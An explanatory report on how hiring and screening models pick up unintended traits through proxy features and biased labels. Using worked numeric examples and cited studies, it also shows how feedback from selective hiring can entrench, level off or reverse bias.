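# Proxy Learning and Feedback Loops in Algorithmic Hiring and Screening

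## How a screening model learns from past employees

A screening model is a computer program that scores or ranks applicants or staff to determine who goes forward. Employers use such models to cut applications down to a number that people can read, and some security agencies use related tools when they vet people for positions of trust. Many of the models give high scores to people who resemble those whom the organisation previously hired, rated well or trusted. This creates two risks. The model may learn to select for a trait that nobody intended, because some information about applicants is correlated with it (proxy learning). The model's choices also affect who gets in, and therefore the data from which the next model learns (a feedback loop).

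Screening comes after an employer has attracted applicants and before anyone interviews them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska et al., 2025) lists the usual tools at this stage: games that measure psychological traits, recorded video interviews that software analyses, questionnaires, and chatbots that ask basic questions. Employers use these tools mostly because they receive so many applications. At the large US company studied in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), each opening drew about 200 applications, and recruiters rejected 95% of applicants on the written application alone.

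### From application to score

Take an applicant to one of the 156 employers covered by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. These employers all bought their screening from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. The applicant plays 12 or 16 short online games. The software turns the play into features, meaning pieces of information about a person that a model reads. With another tool the features might be words in a résumé, years of experience or answers to a questionnaire. The model combines the features into a score between 0 and 1, and a cut-off at 0.5 splits "recommend" from "do not recommend". On average 41.8% of applications fell below the line. A position drew 2,404 applications on average, so a hiring manager was unlikely ever to look at those. (Some clients preferred finer grades, such as five tiers.)

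How does the model get from features to a score? A common method, and the one Li and colleagues started from, is logistic regression. Each feature x gets a weight w, the program adds up the weighted features, and a formula squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The constant b sets the starting level. With a cut-off of 0.5, an application whose sum is 0.4 passes with a score of about 0.60, while one whose sum is −0.4 fails with a score of about 0.40.

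The developer fits the weights to past cases, each with its features and a recorded outcome coded 1 or 0. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that bring the scores as close to those outcomes as the data allow. Li and colleagues used a version called LASSO, which penalizes large weights and so sets the weights of many unhelpful features to exactly zero. The procedure doesn't take into account why a feature is associated with the outcome. If lacrosse appears more often among past successes than past failures, and no other feature accounts for the difference, it gets a positive weight.

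### Target and label

An employer wants to select for a quality such as competence or trustworthiness, called the target. The target usually can't be observed directly, so the model predicts a recorded outcome instead, called the label. Barocas and Selbst explained to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) that an employer who asks for "good" candidates has to define "good" as some specific, measurable property, and that reasonable people will disagree about which. The model is then trained as if the labeled examples were correct. Three kinds of label are common in hiring.

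A screening model can be trained on past decisions by the firm's own staff, and it matters a good deal which decision is used. A model fitted to recruiters' choices of whom to interview will imitate the recruiters. Li and colleagues built one of these for comparison, but they trained their main models to predict whether an applicant would be hired if interviewed. Among applicants the firm interviewed, those with high scores from the main models were more likely to be hired, while scores from the model that imitated recruiters had almost no relation to hiring.

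Still, the label "hired" also records a decision. Li and colleagues define a high-quality applicant as one who meets the firm's own criteria, "whatever that may be", and accepts the offer. At this firm, the hiring team graded candidates on technical skills, communication skills and cultural fit, and then voted. The label therefore reflects whatever influenced the votes, but nothing that happened after the candidate was hired. For a small group of hires, the economists also had performance ratings and promotions. On those measures, the models trained on hiring outcomes seemed to do better than the model that imitated recruiters, though the economists call the evidence noisy.

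A label that records a hiring decision can still be a fairly good proxy for job performance. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports a field experiment at a company that had trained a model to predict which software engineers would pass its interviews. Candidates whom the model picked but human screeners would have rejected were 14% more likely to pass the interview and get an offer than candidates whom both picked, and they were more productive once hired.

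A later outcome, such as a supervisor's rating, sales figures or length of stay, is closer to the work itself. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied a test that graded applicants for low-skilled service jobs at 15 firms as green, yellow or red. Its main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, which was sensible because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks of that were paid training. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Output per hour, recorded for roughly a quarter of the hires, hardly differed by colour. These comparisons include only people who got the job, and a manager who hired a red may have seen something in that person that the test missed. A score can therefore carry information about how long someone will stay but very little about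 how fast they work. Length of stay also doesn't show whether people stayed because they liked the job, had no other offer or never fell out with the boss.

A supervisor's rating of a quality such as trustworthiness records the supervisor's view, even if it looks like the better label. Fabris and colleagues note that the rating can be biased by stereotypes about who is competent and by the personal relationship between manager and employee. Supervisors can also rate only what they see or hear about, and more or less by definition they don't see whether someone is honest when nobody is watching.

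The last common label is being a current employee, which requires no judgement of anybody's work. The developer uses people now in the role as positive examples and some other group as negative ones. Pymetrics, for example, used at least 50 employees per role and random profiles from its own database. The employer influences the label mainly by choosing which employees to offer as examples. The label reflects performance to some extent if the employer picks its best people, but hardly at all if it picks whoever has time to play the games. The positive examples also exclude people who left and people who would have done well but were never hired. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, reviewed the websites of 18 vendors and found one that advertised its product as a way to "[r]eplicate your top performers". The paper observes that any prediction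 based on current staff favours candidates who resemble people already hired. It also concedes that there may be no better choice, since nobody can collect an objective measure of a good employee, and human recruiters have the same problem.

For all three labels, the outcome is known only for people whom somebody selected, a gap economists call selective labels. For example, a firm has no performance rating for an applicant it rejected.

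A model can also go wrong through proxies, which are features or combinations of features that carry information about a trait the model was not given or not meant to use. Barocas and Selbst describe software from the company Evolv that predicted which employees would quit. Distance from home to work was one of the best predictors, but it can also indicate race because American neighbourhoods are segregated, so Evolv dropped it. That proxy was easy to spot, as was the word "women's" in the résumés that Amazon's abandoned hiring tool marked down. A faint pattern spread over hundreds of game measurements is much harder to spot.

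### Language models as screeners

An employer can also skip fitting a model to its own records and ask a general language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, to score a résumé. Its developers first trained it to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of writing, much of it from the web, and then adjusted it using people's judgements of which answers were better. Its standard for a good candidate therefore comes from what people have written about work and workers, the kinds of answers raters preferred, and the employer's instructions.

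If a model is fitted to one firm's staff, an investigator looking for the source of an unwanted preference can at least ask for the training records and check who was in them. With a general model, the source is spread over a vast amount of text that the employer has never seen, and every employer who uses the same model gets much the same preferences. VoxDev's *AI in hiring* describes a large randomised experiment, published in 2025, in which the leading models tested favoured female candidates and marked down Black men with identical qualifications. A firm may also tune a general model on its own past hires, in which case unwanted preferences can come from both sources.

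### Trustworthiness and deference

Suppose the target is trustworthiness. Management research usually starts from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another person's actions, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". In this model, trustworthiness has three parts. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, so one can trust an engineer with a calculation but not with an important customer. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles which that person finds acceptable. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007), which pooled 132 samples, treats ability as the "can-do" part of trustworthiness, and benevolence and integrity as the "will-do" part.

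Mayer and colleagues describe ability, benevolence and integrity as the truster perceives them. An employer wants people who actually have these qualities and can be relied on even when nobody is watching, but a supervisor's rating records only the supervisor's perception. The principles in the definition of integrity need only be acceptable to the person judging, so a manager who counts obedience among them will see integrity in obedient employees. Loyalty, which Colquitt and colleagues list as a synonym for benevolence, can be misjudged in a similar way, since some managers take disagreement for disloyalty.

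Deference is the tendency to follow an authority's judgement or instruction despite having grounds to object. It is not necessarily a vice. A trainee with a private doubt is often right to follow an experienced colleague, and contesting every instruction does not make someone trustworthy.

Suppose two cooks in a restaurant both arrive on time, follow the recipes and do what the head cook asks, and for a year their work looks the same. Then the head cook finds that a tray of chicken has been left out overnight and tells them to serve it anyway. One cook does. The other refuses and, when the head cook insists, goes to the owner. The first cook was deferential all along and the second was trustworthy, but their records up to that day were the same because every earlier order had been reasonable. If the head cook writes the annual ratings, the cook who served the chicken may well get the better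 one.

Mayer and colleagues similarly separate trust from cooperation. People may cooperate with a colleague they do not trust because a powerful manager would punish that colleague for harming them. They run little risk, and their cooperation is poor evidence of how the colleague would behave without the manager. They also mention a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. Staff can predict the boss's reaction, so they are less likely to report problems.

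The authority need not be a person. For example, a kitchen's stock software might list chicken as safe even though it smells off. A cook who would argue with the head cook might accept the software's listing, while a cook who never contradicts the boss might distrust software on principle. The pressures also differ, since a boss can sack people, whereas people mostly defer to a program because it seems objective or has been right before. Deference to a manager and deference to an AI system are therefore separate tendencies, and it takes evidence to show whether people with one also tend to have the other.

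Going along with a machine is sometimes sensible. When the screeners in Cowgill's study learned what the model had concluded, they deferred to it, and the model was the better predictor. Hoffman and colleagues found that managers who overruled the test more often ended up with hires who left sooner. By contrast, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI systems that preferred candidates of particular races. The biased recommendations limited people's agency in the task. Résumés and interview answers usually give an employer weaker evidence of deference than these studies do. They show an AI-trusting stance, meaning expressed confidence in AI outputs and in handing decisions to AI. Such confidence may be well founded, and it amounts to deference only if it persists despite good reasons for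 doubt.

The kitchen example suggests some of the conditions under which a score meant to measure trustworthiness would instead measure deference. The risk is greatest where the records contain few wrong orders, or where the person who gave the wrong order also wrote the rating.

There are several kinds of evidence on this, most of it indirect. Theory can show when such a slide is possible. Documented cases and data from deployed systems mainly concern sex and race, which investigators can often check against records, whereas personnel files seldom record deference. In experiments with language models, researchers can change one sentence in a résumé and see whether the score changes. Workplace studies can test whether supervisors give better ratings to employees who raise problems or to those who keep quiet, and many screening models learn from those ratings.

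## Theory: how a model picks up a trait nobody asked for

Suppose a supervisor has marked each of 100 past employees as trustworthy (1) or not (0), and all 100 are identical on every feature the model uses. The model must give them all the same score. Developers often measure error as the squared gap between score and label, averaged over people. The score that minimizes this error is the share of employees marked trustworthy. If the supervisor marked 70 as trustworthy, the best score is 0.70 and the average error is 0.21.

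Suppose the model also receives the answer to a questionnaire item such as "I rarely question instructions", and the supervisor marked 40 of the 50 people who agreed with it as trustworthy, but only 30 of the 50 who disagreed. The model can now predict 0.80 for those who agreed and 0.60 for those who disagreed, and the average error falls to 0.20. A procedure that minimises error will therefore use the answer. It will do so whether the people who question instructions were really less honest or were just as honest and merely annoyed the supervisor, because both cases produce the same 100 rows of data.

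The same thing happens with hundreds of features. Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the score approaches the average label among people with the same features, which statisticians write as E[label | features]. Logistic regression measures error differently, but the same average minimises that error. Anything that shifts the average label therefore shifts the score.

A model can pick up a trait without anyone intending it. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the screener, the program that scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener. People choose which past cases to use, which outcome to predict and which features to offer. The trainer then uses the data to determine which features count and how much. When several features overlap, it keeps whichever combination predicts best, so a feature's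 presence in the finished model doesn't show that it causes good work.

We can think of a label as the target plus the rater's habits plus random noise. If a supervisor marks people down on days with a headache, the resulting noise averages out over many employees because the headaches are unrelated to anyone's features. But if the supervisor always rates people a bit higher for agreeing in meetings, that is a habit, and more data only makes the estimate of it more precise. The habit carries over into the score if it is consistent and some feature helps predict who benefited. Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) gives the example of an employer that has consistently rejected people with degrees from women's or historically black colleges. A model fitted to those decisions can learn to do the same. The paper describes such discrimination as almost always an unintentional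 result of using the algorithm, which makes its source unusually hard to find.

The standard check on a model does not catch this. Developers hold back some of the past cases, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts the held-back cases. But the same supervisors labelled those cases too, so a model that has learned their habits will score higher than one that hasn't.

### Why deleting a column is not enough

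Deleting the column that records sex prevents a model from learning a preference for men only if the remaining features carry little information about sex, and often they carry a lot. Fabris and colleagues mention vocal timbre in a video interview as a clue to gender, and names and spoken languages in a CV as clues to a migration background. In *Hiring by Algorithm*, Ajunwa, Friedler and colleagues (2016) found that algorithms could predict protected information with high accuracy from data that looked neutral. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, uses the term "redundant encodings" for features that repeat the deleted information in another form.

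A model can infer an applicant's sex by combining many features that each reveal little about it. For example, the averages for men and women might differ by half a standard deviation on each of a set of independent, normally distributed features. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess at someone's sex from one such feature is right about 60% of the time. With ten features it is right 79% of the time, and with a hundred, 99%. Real features carry some of the same information, so each extra one helps less, but a résumé or a set of games can supply hundreds.

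To see what this does to scores, suppose past raters approved 70% of men and 50% of equally good women, and the clues have no other connection with the label. A model without the sex column gives each applicant a mixture of the two rates:

score = P(woman | clues) × 0.50 + P(man | clues) × 0.70

If an applicant's clues make it 60% likely that she is a woman, her score is 0.58. If they make it 99% likely, her score is 0.502, almost what it would have been with the column still in place.

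Prince and Schwarcz (2020) use the term proxy discrimination for cases where a neutral-looking practice is useful to a firm at least partly because it disadvantages a protected group. They argue that the firm may not know why the practice works. In the example above, the clues lower the error only because they reveal sex, but the developer sees just the lower error.

Deleting the proxies as well would often remove information the employer has good reason to want, and Barocas and Selbst point out that there is no obvious way to decide how strong a correlation with a protected group is too strong. The legal scholar Cofone considers blocking attributes ineffective and proposes altering the training data before fitting a model. Deleting a column can even make matters worse, as Kleinberg and colleagues argue about teachers' recommendation letters. Their argument applies equally to references from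 former bosses. If the letters undersell one group, only a model given group membership can learn that members of that group do better than their letters suggest, and adjust for it. The adjustment requires an outcome free of the same prejudice, because if the label is also the former bosses' opinion, the data will not show that the references undersell anyone.

An employer can't start on this remedy when the trait is deference. Personnel files rarely record deference, so there is no column to delete and nothing to compare the remaining features with.

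### The argument that the label matters most

If the data determine the features and weights, the human choices made beforehand deserve most of the attention. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that any discrimination by a screener can be traced entirely to three of these choices: the outcome, the available features, and the training procedure, which includes the choice of past cases. The outcome comes first because a model trained on the wrong label can be very accurate at predicting something the employer didn't want, and better data and engineering will make it more accurate at predicting that, whereas lacking a useful feature makes a model less accurate.

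In one of their examples, a police force that trains a hiring model on arrests will hire officers who are good at making arrests rather than officers who get on well with the neighbourhood. Even a data-entry firm, where output seems easy to count, might choose hours at the desk as its label, which would disadvantage people with duties at home. They think the most important accidental source of such problems may be training a model to predict a human judgement, such as a past hiring decision or a manager's assessment.

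Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, treat badly measured labels as a separate source of bias that is harder to detect than others. Their examples come from health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had been able to examine the inputs, scores and later outcomes of a widely used commercial program in that field.

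US health systems used the program to find patients with complex illnesses who would benefit from extra care. The developer had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year, without using race as a feature. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But at the score above which the program automatically put patients forward for extra care, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of illnesses, probably in part because of poverty, access to care and how doctors treated them. Because cost understated Black patients' need, a program that predicted cost accurately understated it too.

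The researchers then trained new models in the same way on the same kind of data, changing only the label. Among the 3% of patients with the highest predicted costs, 14.1% were Black, compared with 26.7% among the 3% with the highest predicted number of active chronic illnesses. The models differed much less by ordinary measures. The cost model's top 3% accounted for 16.5% of all costs, and the illness model's top 3% for 12.1%. An analyst comparing those figures would have had little reason to suspect that changing the label had nearly doubled the share of Black patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved the cost label, because cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use.

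The manufacturer confirmed the problem on its own data for 3.7 million patients. Changing only the label, to one that combined health and cost, reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that "label biases are fixable".

A performance rating partly reflects how a supervisor responded to an employee, just as a medical bill partly reflects how the health system responded to a patient. Employers would find the remedy harder to copy, however. The researchers could replace costs with a measure closer to health because the hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests, but few employers have comparable data on integrity.

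A bad label also means that extra features can do harm, contrary to common belief. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, proved conditions under which adding a feature improves the prediction of the label but worsens the prediction of the target. In the simplest case, where the feature enters the model linearly, this happens if the feature helps to predict the label but, given the other features, is unrelated to the target or related to it in the opposite direction. If label and target differ only by independent random noise, more information helps. They tested whether extra features did harm on a synthetic version of the health data. However many places the care programme had, a model predicting cost from 150 features found fewer of the patients who went on to have three or more chronic diseases than one with 128 features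 that left out past costs and demographics.

### A worked example with two traits

The following illustration is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. Let T be a person's integrity and D their deference, both bell-shaped with average 0 and variance 1, and independent of each other. A supervisor's rating, the label, is

L = 0.8T + 0.6D

The supervisor therefore cares about both traits, but more about integrity. The variance of L is 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the rating correlates 0.8 with integrity and 0.6 with deference.

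Suppose first that the employer could select the top 10% on the rating itself. On a bell curve, these people score more than 1.28 standard deviations above average, and their mean score is 1.755 standard deviations above it (the height of the curve at the cut-off, 0.1755, divided by 0.10). Multiplying by the two correlations puts the group 0.8 × 1.755 = 1.40 standard deviations above average in integrity and 0.6 × 1.755 = 1.05 in deference, a result an employer might be quite happy with.

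But applicants have no rating yet, so the model must estimate both traits from features. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the trait rather than noise. Suppose the features measure integrity with a reliability of 0.25 and deference with a reliability of 0.81, which correspond to correlations of 0.5 and 0.9 between measurement and trait. This gap is an assumption, but a plausible one, because an application may show how agreeable someone is towards authority but can hardly show how they behave when nobody is watching.

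The best estimate of a trait from a noisy measurement shrinks towards the average, and its variance equals the reliability. Its covariance with the true trait is the same number. Writing T̂ and D̂ for the two estimates, the best predictor of the rating is

S = 0.8T̂ + 0.6D̂

- Variance of S: 0.64 × 0.25 + 0.36 × 0.81 = 0.4516, so its standard deviation is 0.672.
- Correlation with integrity: (0.8 × 0.25) / 0.672 = 0.30.
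- Correlation with deference: (0.6 × 0.81) / 0.672 = 0.72.

The top 10% on this score are 0.52 standard deviations above average in integrity and 1.27 above average in deference. The employer ends up selecting mostly for deference, even though the supervisor gave integrity more weight and the model captured the supervisor's preferences correctly.

A trait's influence on the score depends on its weight in the label multiplied by how reliably the features reveal it. Here that product is 0.20 for integrity and 0.486 for deference. With weights of 0.8 for integrity and 0.6 for deference, deference outweighs integrity once the features reveal it more than a third more reliably, so a reliability of 0.34 would have been enough. The trait that is easiest to read can dominate a score even if the raters cared more about another one.

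If the developer removes every feature that reveals deference, the score's correlation with integrity rises from 0.30 to 0.50 and its correlation with deference drops to zero. This is the simplest case in Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, because the deference features help predict the rating but are unrelated to integrity. However, the score's correlation with the rating falls from 0.67 to 0.40. A developer who compares the two models by how well they predict ratings, as is normal, will keep the original model, which is worse at finding people of integrity.

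### Changing the assumptions

The example assumes that the two traits are independent and that the rating rewards deference. The table shows what happens to the best predictor when either assumption changes, with the reliabilities kept at 0.25 and 0.81.

| Case | Correlation with integrity | Correlation with deference |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Traits correlate at +0.5 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
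| Traits correlate at −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Rating gives no weight to deference, traits independent | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Rating gives no weight to deference, traits correlate at +0.5 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

If deferential people also tend to have more integrity, the score gets better at finding integrity, and the case for removing the deference features weakens. Once the correlation between the two traits exceeds about 0.38, removing those features does more harm than good, because deference is then a useful clue to integrity. If people of integrity are instead somewhat more inclined to object, the score is nearly useless for finding them. At a correlation of −0.3, the top 10% of scorers would be only 0.29 standard deviations above average in integrity.

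If the rating gives no weight to deference and the traits are independent, the problem disappears, because the deference features don't help predict the rating. This is the best answer to the worry, but whether it applies is an empirical question. A later section reviews the evidence on whether real supervisors reward deference.

In the last row, the supervisor rates integrity alone, yet the score still tracks deference (0.70) more closely than integrity (0.61). The model relies on deference because it is easy to read and correlates with integrity. This can be defended, since the score would track integrity less well (0.50) without the deference features. But it disadvantages people who have integrity and are not deferential, such as the cook who refused to serve the spoiled chicken. And if the correlation between deference and integrity dates from years when nearly every order was reasonable,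 as in that kitchen, it may not hold when a bad order comes.

The arithmetic is simplified. Real traits may not follow a bell curve, and one feature may reveal both integrity and deference, which would make it impossible to separate them cleanly. The example shows that a model meant to select for integrity can end up selecting for deference without bad intent or bad statistics, but not how often this happens.

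### Is a model easier to correct than a recruiter?

Human recruiters have the same problem. Agreeableness is easier to see in an interview than honesty, and Kleinberg and colleagues note that people who learned from the same skewed records would probably form the same mistaken impressions. They argue that a model is still preferable because people can examine it. Recruiters may lie about their reasons and often don't know them. With a model, an investigator can look up which outcome it predicts and which data it was trained on, and can change one characteristic of an applicant to see whether the score moves. They concede that the investigator has to run the model to learn what it does, because reading the code isn't enough. These checks are possible only if the firm keeps the training data and the model and lets someone examine them, which Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require.

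The health-care case supports them on label problems in particular. The researchers found the fault in the program's records, and the manufacturer tested a repair on millions of patients. It is hard to imagine doing that with thousands of doctors' private judgements. The doctors who reviewed the program's suggestions corrected only a small part of the bias: 19.2% of the people they enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% if the health system had enrolled patients by score alone. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a later method that could pick out the less biased label from a sample of 1,024 patients.

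The argument is weaker for deference, because some of the proposed checks would not find it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that an outsider could rerun the training to see whether a firm had tampered with its model, since an untampered model should be about as accurate as the outsider's. The score in the two-trait example would pass this check, because it is the best possible predictor of the rating and the outsider would arrive at the same one. Another check, changing a single characteristic, works well for sex or race, where the investigator knows what to change. For deference, someone first has to suspect it and decide which answers or phrases express it.

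A repair like the one in health care would also need a measure of integrity that doesn't come from the supervisor who likes agreement. That measure need not cover everyone. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting the true outcome for a small group, even one too small to train a model on, and using it to see which features help predict the target and which only help predict the label.

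## Theory: when selection feeds back into the data

The models in the last section learned once, from a fixed set of records. Suppose instead that a restaurant chain uses a screening model to hire cooks and refits it every year. Rejected applicants never cook for the chain, so nobody finds out how they would have done. The cooks the chain hires become examples for the next year's model. After some years, a few of them become head cooks and write the ratings that later models learn from.

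Each of these is a feedback loop, and they behave differently. Feedback can make a bias grow, keep it fixed, let it level off, or even reverse it, though people often talk as if it always makes the bias grow.

### People who never get in

The selective labels problem, in which outcomes are missing for people who were turned down, also occurs outside hiring. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalizing the problem for machine learning in 2017. Medical statisticians had long known of a similar problem, verification bias, in which estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be wrong because doctors give the definitive test only to some patients.

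Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, use a deliberately simple example to prove how bad this feedback can get. Every applicant would succeed if accepted, and a feature unrelated to success splits them 90 to 10. The model has a single weight, applied to this feature, and the weight can't be negative. If the model were fitted to all applicants, the weight would be zero and everyone would be accepted. But if the first model has a small positive weight, it accepts only the 10% group. They all succeed, and refitting the model to their outcomes pushes the weight up to the highest value the developer allows. The model is then right about everyone it accepts, but it rejects the other 90%, who would also have succeeded.

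*Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) uses the term "censoring" for cases where a model rejects the same kind of person in every round, so that no outcome ever corrects it. Censoring isn't necessarily a mistake, since the people rejected might have done badly, but nobody can tell without observing their outcomes.

In one simulation, a lender received 100 new applications in each of 12 rounds and refitted its model after each round. About 15% of applicants belonged to a group whose successes were missing from the initial data. The model approved no one from this group in any round. When the simulation started from representative data, the model approved 58.6% of the same group.

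Anyone choosing between the two models from the lender's own records would have picked the worse one. Chien and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random good applicant above a random bad one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the cases the lender had records for, the censoring model scored 0.795 and the model trained on representative data scored 0.779. On the whole population, the censoring model scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777.

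The loop can start from wrong records as well as missing ones. In another of their examples, 70% of a group would succeed, but the records show 40% of those successes as failures. The recorded success rate is 42%, below the 50% cut-off, so the model rejects the whole group. A supervisor who marks down honest people for objecting could have the same effect. Replacing that supervisor later wouldn't help by itself, because the firm would no longer be hiring such people for the new supervisor to rate.

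One remedy is to accept some rejected applicants at random. In the simulation, accepting 1% of them this way raised the excluded group's approval rate to 14.6% and accuracy on the whole population to 0.738. But random acceptance gathers data slowly when the group is small. If the group makes up 1% of rejected applicants, only one in 10,000 of those rejected will be a group member accepted at random. There are also ethical objections to giving people jobs they may fail in or loans they may fail to repay. *Hiring as Exploration* tested a more directed version, which favours applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, and a later section gives the results.

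Chien and colleagues also tried telling rejected applicants what to change before applying again, which raised the group's approval rate to 41.6%. This works best when the change really makes success more likely, as when a borrower saves more money. With a trust score, the advice might be to "agree more strongly that you rarely question instructions". Applicants would learn to sound deferential, which would give the employer no information about their integrity.

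Valdrighi and colleagues avoid random acceptance by setting upper and lower limits on each rejected person's chance of success and fitting the model to the worst case within those limits. In a lending simulation, their method performed nearly as well as a model that had every outcome. Narrower limits give a better guarantee, so the method needs some knowledge of the people who were turned down, and few employers have that knowledge about integrity.

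Rejected people may also stop applying. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) simulated a similar process in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, using an online platform whose users left if it recommended nothing to them. New users tended to come from whichever group was already larger. One group shrank from 504 of 1,000 users to 89. If outspoken people hear that a firm never hires people like them, fewer of them could apply, and even a perfect model would then have few of them to choose from.

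### People who get in become the training data

The standard account of a runaway loop comes from policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models an officer who patrols one of two districts each day. The model uses an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and goes to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added. Crimes in the other district add no balls.

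If the two districts have the same crime rate, the share of red balls eventually settles at a random value whose odds depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. With one ball of each colour, every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely, so the officer never finds out that the districts are alike. If the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of black balls approaches 100%, and the officer ends up going only to B. If the officer divided visits in proportion to crime, he or she would go to B on about 52% of days.

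Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with drug-crime figures from Oakland, California, comparing the two districts with the most recorded incidents. One district should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police go, reduced the error but did not remove it.

Ensign and colleagues correct for this feedback by discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often officers visit each district. If 90% of patrols go to district A, the police drop 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. The urn then settles at the true ratio. This assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and the researchers warn that the correction may fail if recording is skewed.

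If colleges replace districts and good hires replace crimes, the urn model describes a firm that hires from two colleges in proportion to its past successes from each. The urn model produces runaway feedback because it counts good hires without dividing by the total number hired from each college. A screening model that predicts how well hires perform uses rates instead. If 10% of one college's graduates and 11% of the other's do well, it will estimate roughly those rates however many the firm hires from each, as long as it keeps hiring some from both.

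The urn better describes models trained to predict whether someone is a current employee. Each hire of a given type gives such a model another positive example, whether or not that person does the job well. A firm that has mostly hired agreeable people will therefore hire more of them, and its next model will learn from even more examples of agreeable employees.

### A biased gatekeeper can help the people it held back

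Many writers also expect runaway feedback loops in hiring models. Gebru (2019) argues in *Race and Gender* that tools like Amazon's create them. In Gebru's account, people from marginalized groups do badly in a hostile workplace, the model learns that they are unlikely to succeed, and its choices produce more biased data. Gebru does not model this formally, and the main formal result on the question partly contradicts the argument.

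Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, consider managers who hire someone from a disfavoured group only if that person clears a higher bar. The managers also notice things that never reach the file, such as how an applicant handled a hard question. A model later learns to predict performance from the files of the people hired. For any given file, its prediction is

average performance of everyone with that file + average unrecorded advantage of those hired

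Holding one group to a higher standard doesn't change the first part but increases the second, because managers hire only the group's strongest members. The more biased the managers were against a group, the more the model favours it. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal.

Take two equally good groups, A and B, whose members all have the same file. In each group a quarter of applicants have a 20% chance of doing well in the job, a quarter 40%, a quarter 60% and a quarter 80%. The managers can tell who is who. They hire anyone from A with a chance of at least 40%, but from B only those with 80%. These invented numbers give very different models depending on the label:

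| What the model predicts | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|
| Doing well, learned from hires only | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Being hired, learned from all applicants | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Being hired and doing well, learned from all applicants | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Being rated as doing well, learned from hires only, when raters miss 40% of B's successes | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The true average is 0.50 in both groups. The top row shows bias reversal. In the next two rows, the label records the managers' decision, so the model inherits their bias, as Rambachan and Roth also prove. Counting rejected applicants as failures is enough to cause this.

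Reversal depends on several assumptions. Outcomes must exist only for people who were hired, and the model must learn from them alone. The managers must know something relevant that the file doesn't show, since otherwise a higher bar would not pick out better people among those with the same file. The bias must take the form of a higher bar, since stereotypes or poorer judgement of one group might have other effects. The model must also be able to tell the groups apart, either from a column that records group membership or from other features. If it can do so only partly, the effect can be in either direction.

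Above all, the outcome must be measured fairly. Rambachan and Roth explicitly assume this, and the bottom row of the table shows why the assumption is needed. That row uses the kind of error described in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), in which some of one group's good results are recorded as bad. In this example, the reversal holds if raters miss fewer than a quarter of B's successes, and above that the model favours A again.

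The economists Rambachan and Roth tested their result on records of New York police stops from 2008 to 2013. In policing, the bias runs in the opposite direction because prejudiced officers search Black people on weaker grounds and so find contraband on a smaller share of them. Rambachan and Roth removed some of the real searches from the data to simulate police forces with different levels of prejudice. As prejudice increased, a model trained to predict whether searches found contraband put fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model trained to predict who was searched put more there.

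Even when reversal holds, the model can still be inaccurate. In the example, it overrates both groups, and B by more. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022) compares how well a firm does with each kind of algorithm and finds that reversal serves it better only where discrimination is low enough. Reversal also requires some of the disfavoured group to be hired. If the managers hire nobody from B, the model has no data on how B's members perform, and the censoring problem returns.

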